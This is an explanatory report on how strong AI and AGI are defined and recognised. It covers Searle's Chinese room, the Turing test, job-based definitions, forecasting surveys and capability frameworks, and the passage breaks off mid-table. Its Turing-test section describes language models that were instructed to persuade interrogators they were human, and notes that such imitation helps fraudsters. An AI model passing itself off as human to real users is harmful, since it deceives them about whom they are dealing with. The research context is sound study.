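# Operational definitions of strong AI and criteria for recognising it

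## Strong AI as a claim about minds and as a claim about abilities

The term "strong AI" has two meanings in the study of artificial intelligence (AI). The American philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 to name the thesis that a computer running the right program has a mind. Many later writers instead use it for a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, whether or not it has a mind. Such a machine is also called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Neither meaning implies the other, since a machine might do all the work of an office without having a mind, or might have a simple mind and be bad at most things.

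In this report, "Searle's strong AI" refers to the older thesis, and "strong AI" alone means an AI system defined by its level of ability. Writers have tried to define that level by the jobs a system can take over, the range of its abilities, how fast it learns or whether it can improve itself, and a machine that meets one definition may not meet another.

### Searle's thesis and the Chinese room

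*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes two views of AI. On the "weak" view, a computer is a tool for studying the mind that lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. On the "strong" view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind": it literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle did not object to the weak view. His target was work like that of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program used stored information about restaurants to print the answer a person would give. Supporters of strong AI in Searle's sense counted that as understanding.

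Searle offered a thought experiment, the Chinese room, against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols by shape alone. He follows the rules and hands back the symbols they prescribe. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, the symbols he hands back are answers, and the rules are a computer program. Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives one of the argument's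 two premises as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", meaning that rules about the shapes of symbols do not supply what the symbols mean.

The best-known answer, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system of person, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese, even if the person does not. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head and leave the room, and would still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised program then forms a second system inside the same head, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in such a system is that the answers come out right. The same charge can be made against Searle, since his certainty that nothing in the head understands Chinese rests on what the English-speaking person would notice.

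For a definition of strong AI by ability, it does not matter who wins this dispute. The thought experiment grants the machine perfect outward performance from the start. Searle wrote that two systems could both pass a test of conversation though only one of them understood, which is a claim about what performance proves, and no reason to expect performance to fall short. If a machine could run a factory or do original science, the Chinese room would give nobody grounds to deny that it did so. (Searle's later argument that machines without consciousness pose no threat is a further step, and needs premises of its own.)

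### How the term came to mean a level of ability

By 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" in the newer sense, to describe a machine's abilities. *Long Live AI* (2005), a short piece he wrote for Forbes that is preserved by The Kurzweil Library, defines it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" and predicts that the hardware for it would exist by 2020. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes his definition of the opposite term, "narrow" AI, as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, such as routing phone calls. Narrow AI in this sense is a kind of machine, whereas Searle's weak AI was a modest opinion about what computers are good for.

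The name AGI came out of dissatisfaction with the term "strong AI". Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that they had two objections to "strong AI". Using it could lead people to call existing systems "weak", which seemed rude to their makers and odd for a system like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. The term also already had Searle's meaning. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book appeared under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology.

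Goertzel describes Searle's strong AI as the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one. Searle words it slightly differently, saying that the right program is enough for a mind. Someone would use the assumption about behaviour to argue for this thesis, and Searle uses the Chinese room to attack both.

The older sense is still in use. The Open University's *Strong artificial intelligence*, a course text, explains the term in Searle's words and adds that such systems may be sentient. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* combines the two senses. Its example of a system that would be both AGI and strong AI has consciousness and the intelligence of an average person. Readers who see a claim that strong AI is near, or impossible, therefore need to check which sense the writer means.

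The related term "superintelligence" referred to ability from early on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He deliberately left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things no single person can, he did not count them as intellects, and they perform worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

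People usually rank narrow AI lowest, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this single ranking is a mistake. A chess program ranks below people despite beating them at chess, because its range is so small, so the ranking already combines how well a system performs with how widely. Real systems mix superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. Placing such a system on one scale requires deciding how much each ability counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is better than many rivals that would give quite different scores. If they are right, there is no definite moment at which a machine reaches "human level". Anyone who uses the phrase has to choose the abilities and the pass mark, and should state those choices openly.

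### Operational definitions and what they can miss

An operational definition specifies a procedure and the result that decides whether a term applies. A swimming club might define "can swim" as covering 25 metres in a pool without touching the bottom or the side. Two instructors who disagree about what swimming is will still agree on which children have passed.

Most proposed criteria for strong AI fall short of a full definition, and they differ in how much they are supposed to prove. A necessary condition is one that every qualifying case must meet. Swimmers must be able to float, for example, though many people who can float cannot swim. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. Anyone who has swum across the English Channel can swim, though most swimmers could never do it. An indicator only makes a conclusion more likely. A child who has had a year of lessons can probably swim, and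 we can infer this because we know how lessons usually turn out. We have no such track record for a new kind of machine, so an indicator that works well for people can be worth very little when applied to one.

A test can also mislead when everyone follows the procedure correctly. The child's parents may want to know whether the child is safe near water, but the club has only tested whether the child can swim 25 metres in a warm, still pool, and a river is cold and moving. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure, where a construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as safety or intelligence. An operational definition lets people agree on who passed, but showing that the test is valid requires separate evidence.

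IQ tests illustrate how a test that is valid for people can be invalid for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) can already score above the human average. In people, skill at the puzzles in these tests perhaps goes along with broader abilities. But a correlation in humans does not justify assuming that a program that is good at the puzzles also has those broader abilities.

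### Turing's imitation game

The most famous attempt at an operational test is thirty years older than Searle's paper. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He declined to define its terms, since basing a definition on ordinary usage would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, who sit apart from the interrogator, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine's rival is a man. In the version that became standard, the sex of the players doesn't matter, and the interrogator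 tries to tell a person from a machine.

Because the answers are typed, the interrogator cannot judge by looks or voice, but may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply to the addition question comes after about thirty seconds and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine that thinks in its own way might fail to pass for a man, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and faulty arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Passing was supposed to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have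 no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark.

### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

About seventy-five years after Turing proposed the imitation game, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had passed the three-party version. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer replication. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators detected older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

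The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The machine was one of four: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. ELIZA was included as a check, because if interrogators could not spot even ELIZA, a score near 50 per cent for the other machines would show only that people were guessing.

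Jones and Bergen also varied the prompt, the text a language model receives before a conversation. They told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

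| Machine | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the humans it was compared with. Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17 per cent.

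### Why a pass settled little

The results are solid evidence that machines can pass for people in a short chat, but it is harder to treat them as evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent because it was given a description of a character. The description did not teach the model mathematics or a trade, so the score should hardly have changed if the game measured general ability. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA on any ordinary view, so a test that does not separate them has failed as a test of intelligence.

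Jones and Bergen defend the result against the complaint about prompts. They argue that every program needs some instructions and that further training could build the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. They add that tricks of style cannot fully explain the result, since the machine has to look more human than a real person in the same game. These arguments seem right and support the claim that the models are good at imitation. They give less support to the claim that the models are generally able, because Jones and Bergen themselves say the need for a persona shows that the models could not easily work out on their own what would seem human.

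Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. They mostly cited the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation to explain their verdicts. A witness's lack of knowledge about something was among the more accurate reasons for judging it human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

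A study from Finland suggests that even this depends on who is judging. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with comparatively little training text and whose written and spoken forms differ widely. They let the model write its own role prompt so that their own skill would not affect the result. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly at the end, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who wrote that colloquial Finnish had revealed the human were right in 2 cases out of 23, wrong in 15 and undecided in the rest. In earlier games of this type, where people posed as members of a group they did not belong to, language had been the most reliable clue.

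Segersven and Henttonen infer that a pass partly reflects what judges know about AI. The judges' written reasons are consistent with this, but the researchers did not link the judges' games to their answers about AI use. Jones and Bergen also found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots often. Knowing about AI in general may be different from knowing that it can now write slang. The Finnish sample is also small for a test that a machine passes if the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance. With 36 verdicts, a machine would usually pass even if judges could pick out the human six times in ten. GPT-4.5's result in San Diego does not have this weakness, because it was significantly above 50 per cent.

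Passing the Turing test does not change the case for strong AI in Searle's sense, because his Chinese room argument already assumes a pass. If strong AI means a level of ability, passing is not necessary, as Turing allowed, because a machine that adds faster than any person would have to hide this to pass. It is not sufficient either, because fifteen minutes of chat includes no long piece of work and nothing the machine must learn from scratch. Unlike many other tests, though, it lets an interrogator change the subject and press on a weak answer. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model may do well on them by having memorised similar material. Jones and Bergen argue that a pass indicates that a machine can stand in for a person in a brief conversation without the other party noticing, which is useful to firms that automate customer service and to fraudsters.

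## Defining strong AI by the jobs it can do

A short conversation barely tests whether a machine can do the finished work that employers pay for, so several definitions of strong AI compare machines with workers directly. These similar-sounding definitions differ in which workers, which work and what price they specify, and those differences can shift the expected arrival of strong AI by decades.

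### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 the American AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do. Until machines pass, Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably.

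*What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the test "even more demanding" than Goertzel's proposal, which requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program without a body cannot get a full score, however good it is at desk work.

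The score also depends on whether one counts occupations, jobs or wages. Imagine a town with 1,000 workers and ten occupations. Nine occupations employ 10 people each, and the other 910 people pick fruit. A machine that can do everything except pick fruit can do 90 per cent of the occupations but only 9 per cent of the jobs. If the nine small occupations pay ten times as much as fruit picking, the machine can do work worth about half of the town's wages.

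No human could pass the employment test, since nobody can do more than a small share of the jobs in an economy. A machine that fails it may therefore still be as intelligent as any person. A defender can answer that most people could learn many jobs if they had the time, and Nilsson did hope for a single system that people could teach to do different jobs. But ten thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, would score the same on his test as one machine that had learned all ten thousand.

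### OpenAI's charter and Ng's Turing-AGI test

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than Nilsson's, which required only acceptable work, but it applies only to most of the economy. The charter includes no test and doesn't say whether "most" refers to occupations, jobs or wages, which would matter a great deal in the fruit-picking town. It also doesn't specify whether the humans are average employees or leading experts, whether building and nursing count, or whether a system that costs more than the people it outperforms would qualify.

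This may be acceptable in a mission statement, although the meaning of AGI later mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on a future AGI and more on the present.

A document from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines AGI more tightly, as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. This excludes physical jobs such as roofer's helper. The definition still includes no procedure for checking whether a system qualifies.

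In January 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed such a procedure, the Turing-AGI test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes a candidate that works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software, much as a remote employee would. A judge designs several days of work, such as training the candidate as a call-centre operator and then having it take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

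Ng's test does not reveal the task to the candidate in advance, because AI companies can tune a model to a published benchmark, even without meaning to. As in Turing's game, the judge can ask for anything, but the candidate does not have to pose as a human. Simulated typing errors had helped programs fool the judges of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest, and Ng thinks a test should measure useful work instead. He also wants to reduce hype, and would welcome a contest that every system failed. He accuses businesses of lowering the bar for AGI so that they can say it is close, which he says misleads students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments.

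Ng does not say how many judges or jobs a pass requires, who scores the work, or how much the machine may cost. The number of jobs matters because a machine that can answer calls might be unable to audit accounts. If many judges chose from many occupations, the test would work like a random sample of remote jobs, and a pass would be good evidence about untested jobs. A pass with one judge and one job would show little more than that the machine can do that job.

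### The terms that surveys use

Surveys need a milestone that respondents can date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used two in their autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Neither specifies whether the human worker is average or outstanding, and full automation explicitly allows a different machine for each job.

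The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute put this definition to a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). For the forecast to come true, more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists. This vote makes the definition operational, but its reliability depends on the panel's judgement.

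| Definition | Amount of work | Human standard | Physical work | Cost limit | Use or sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Share of jobs | Acceptable work | Included | None | Not required |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most" valuable work | Better than "humans" | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Turing-AGI test | Whatever the judge sets | Skilled professional | Excluded | None | Not required |
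| HLMI | Every task | Better than "human workers" | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than "human workers" | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| June 2026 panel | 90% of tasks in each desk occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Five times human labour | Must be on sale |

### How the wording moves the forecasts

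Grace and colleagues found a gap of 69 years between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour, although the two should arrive almost together. Jobs are largely made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The combined forecast from 1,714 researchers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI at 2047, while the one from 774 researchers put a 50 per cent chance of full automation at 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed gaps of more than sixty years.

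The researchers do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and others may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Specialists can also misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the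 survey's wording excludes deployment.

Even the form of the question affected the answers. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

The share of tasks that a definition requires AI to do has a similar effect. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could automate given shares of the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median answers gave an even chance of automating 90 per cent of those tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50 years.

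In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, published in June, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75 per cent in 2065, so after including the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not agree by 2100, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher standard than the 90th percentile and omits the cost limit.

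The panel's dates may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

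Other groups expect strong AI much sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median forecast among participants in its exercise for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Leaving out physical work probably explains part of the difference from 2047, but the size of its effect is unknown because the exercise also surveyed different people at a later date. The 2018 and 2023 surveys are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because each put differently worded questions to people from one population.

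*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey in which two groups responded very differently to the same wording. Over half of the staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, while only 5 per cent of US workers expect this of their own jobs. Both groups could be right, since they do different work. But 39 per cent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so many Americans apparently find it easier to imagine AI producing one brilliant result than doing most of their job.

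### Metaculus's composite questions

Testing a machine in thousands of occupations would be slow and expensive. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, instead uses short lists of tests that stand in for general ability. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions for a "weakly general" system. A second question, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, sets four harder conditions for a "general" one. Each question requires a single unified system to meet all four of its conditions.

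| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve | An average of 90% on exam questions from many fields |
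| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, read from images | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | All 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

By February 2026 three of the weaker conditions seemed to have been met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, which credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, and counts only the Atari game as outstanding. The tally draws on three models, whereas the question requires one system. This probably matters little, since a later model can usually do what its predecessors could.

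The Turing test is more doubtful. The Loebner Prize has stopped running, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". For the weaker AGI question, the site's administrators took the condition to require judges who know the subject reasonably well and try to expose the machine, but the interrogators in the GPT-4.5 experiment mostly made small talk.

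Language models met one of the harder conditions, the one on exam questions, in 2024. The two-hour conversation is a much longer test than any of Jones and Bergen's games, and the model car task requires a robot.

Neither question had resolved by late October 2026, when Metaculus showed a median date of September 2027 for the weaker one and November 2030 for the stronger. By early December, the median for the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had moved to April 2030. A year earlier the medians had been October 2027 and June 2033. In a year of fast progress, the forecast for general AI moved about three years earlier, while the forecast for weakly general AI hardly changed. One likely reason is that the weaker question now depends less on what AI can do than on whether somebody tests an AI on an old video game under the right conditions and the administrators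 accept the result.

Requiring all four tests at once guards against a system that is good at only one of them, but it also means that one odd condition can delay a positive verdict. A machine that could run a company would fail to meet the stronger question's conditions if it could not assemble a model Ferrari. It is also possible that a machine that met every condition might be unable to hold down an office job for a month, because the longest conversation test lasts two hours and no test resembles a long project with colleagues.

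### Jobs that change once machines do part of them

If a test compares machines with today's workers, its standard changes each time a machine improves, because the workers' jobs come to consist of the tasks machines don't do. Suppose a translator used to draft and polish translations of contracts. A program now writes the drafts, and the translator spends the day correcting them and talking to clients. The program can do most of the translator's old job but little of the current one.

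Fixing a date solves this, which is why the June 2026 panel's definition refers to performance in 2025. But a fixed standard becomes outdated as jobs change. By 2050, a machine might do everything that office workers did in 2025 while millions of people work in occupations created since.

Jobs can also disappear without a machine having learned to do them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a text for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of just taking over people's tasks. Electricity companies once sent people from house to house to read meters. Many meters now send in their own readings, so no machine had to learn to find the right house. A score like Nilsson's counts each such redesign as progress towards human-level AI, though it may need no intelligence.

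Counting tasks instead of jobs avoids part of the problem, since a task can stay the same while employers change which jobs include it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and collected over 60,000 judgements of AI output from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, success on most text-based tasks will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030.

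This is strong evidence that AI is improving across a broad range of office work, but the standard is "minimally sufficient quality", well below the HLMI standard of doing the work better than people. An AI system can also score highly on separate tasks without being able to do a whole job. If a project has ten steps, each step succeeds nine times in ten, and a failure at any step ruins the result, the project succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. A worker would normally notice a failed step and repair it. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* distinguishes AI systems, which still complete tasks, from people, who pursue goals.

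Another way to deal with jobs changing over time is to ask what an employer would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) counts an AI as an "Automated Coder" if the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to research, asking whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. It forecasts that the answer will become yes during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

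This comparison needs no list of tasks, so it does not matter how the job has changed. It is also easier to satisfy than HLMI for the same occupation. A machine might be worse than people at a tenth of the work and still be the better choice because it is much faster at the rest. The drawback is that no company faces this choice, because a company can keep both its engineers and its AI. Outsiders therefore have to estimate which it would prefer.

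### Able machines that nobody hires

If a system reads hospital scans better and more cheaply than radiologists do, then under the 2023 survey's wording, machines can do that part of a radiologist's job. This holds even if the law requires a radiologist to read every scan and no hospital ever buys the system. That seems right if strong AI is a level of ability, because a ban on using a machine does not make it less able. The economic effects of AI depend heavily on adoption, which also depends on law and habit. The Argument notes that adoption is faster in technology firms than in health care.

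A company's decision to replace workers with a machine is also poor evidence that the machine can match their abilities. Automated phone menus took over much of the work of switchboard operators, although the early ones understood nothing that callers said. Companies accepted the worse service because the menus were cheap.

Nobody can observe feasibility directly. For the 39 specific tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. When no laboratory chooses to, people can disagree indefinitely about whether the task is feasible. A trial on real work, like the one Ng proposes, would settle more, but someone has to run it before there is a market for the machine.

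Another difficulty is that the exception for work in which being human is an advantage has unclear limits. It clearly covers jurors, and it may also cover priests, nannies and baristas whose regulars come in to chat. If it covers every job in which some customers would rather deal with a person, "every occupation" includes only jobs in which no customer has that preference, and full automation of labour becomes much easier to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition that the system be commercially available makes its definition harder to meet. A company could build a machine that did all of its office work, keep it for its own use, and not have AGI by that definition.

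## Defining strong AI by the range of its abilities

Definitions based on jobs change as the economy changes, and a machine may fail at a job for many different reasons. Researchers can instead list people's mental abilities, test a machine on each and compare its scores with people's. This gives a profile of the machine's strengths and weaknesses without requiring anyone to employ it first. The result depends on which abilities are on the list, which people the machine has to match and how the separate scores are combined into one verdict.

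### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Position* and proposed a grid called Levels of AGI. One side of the grid is depth, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is breadth, which is the range of tasks it can do at that depth. At every level above the lowest, the system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared only with those of adults fluent in English.

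| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
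| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It may reach a higher level on some tasks. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI", the framework's first level of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) incorrectly describes the framework as placing current systems below any level of genuine AGI.

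The framework classifies systems by their capabilities, whatever processes produce them. A system does not have to be conscious, or think or understand as people do. Morris and colleagues give a practical reason, which is that scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious but can measure what it does. No level therefore requires strong AI in Searle's sense. A system also does not have to be deployed to qualify for a level.

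A system's rating can depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at the Expert level because it drew better than most people can, but they added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the instructions needed to get its best images.

The framework does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people also have gaps, yet in the same passage they say that a system which passes "the majority" of a future benchmark can be assumed to have the level. A system that did competent work on 60 tasks out of 100 would reach Level 2 under the majority standard but stay at Level 1 under the stricter one. Breadth also has only two categories, narrow and general, although many systems could fall between a chess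 program and a system that can do most office tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several steps. *Levels of AGI* provides a useful vocabulary, but it is not yet an operational definition because it lacks a set of tasks and a pass mark.

The standard is also more demanding than the word "competent" suggests. No person could meet it, just as no person could pass Nilsson's employment test, because a median translator is almost never also a median programmer, accountant and tax lawyer.

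A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4, which had been "Virtuoso", but still used models from September 2023 as examples. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites the revision as a sign that AI has not reached the Competent level, but the old examples make it weak evidence. Todd's own list of failures is more informative. Models available at the time, such as GPT-5.4, were still worse than almost everyone at running a project for more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at learning from experience over more than about a week.

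### The score out of 100 for a "well-educated adult"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of what *Levels of AGI* leaves open. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many kinds of mental test and using factor analysis to find which scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory test usually do well at another, both tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

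Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
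| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a detail from yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
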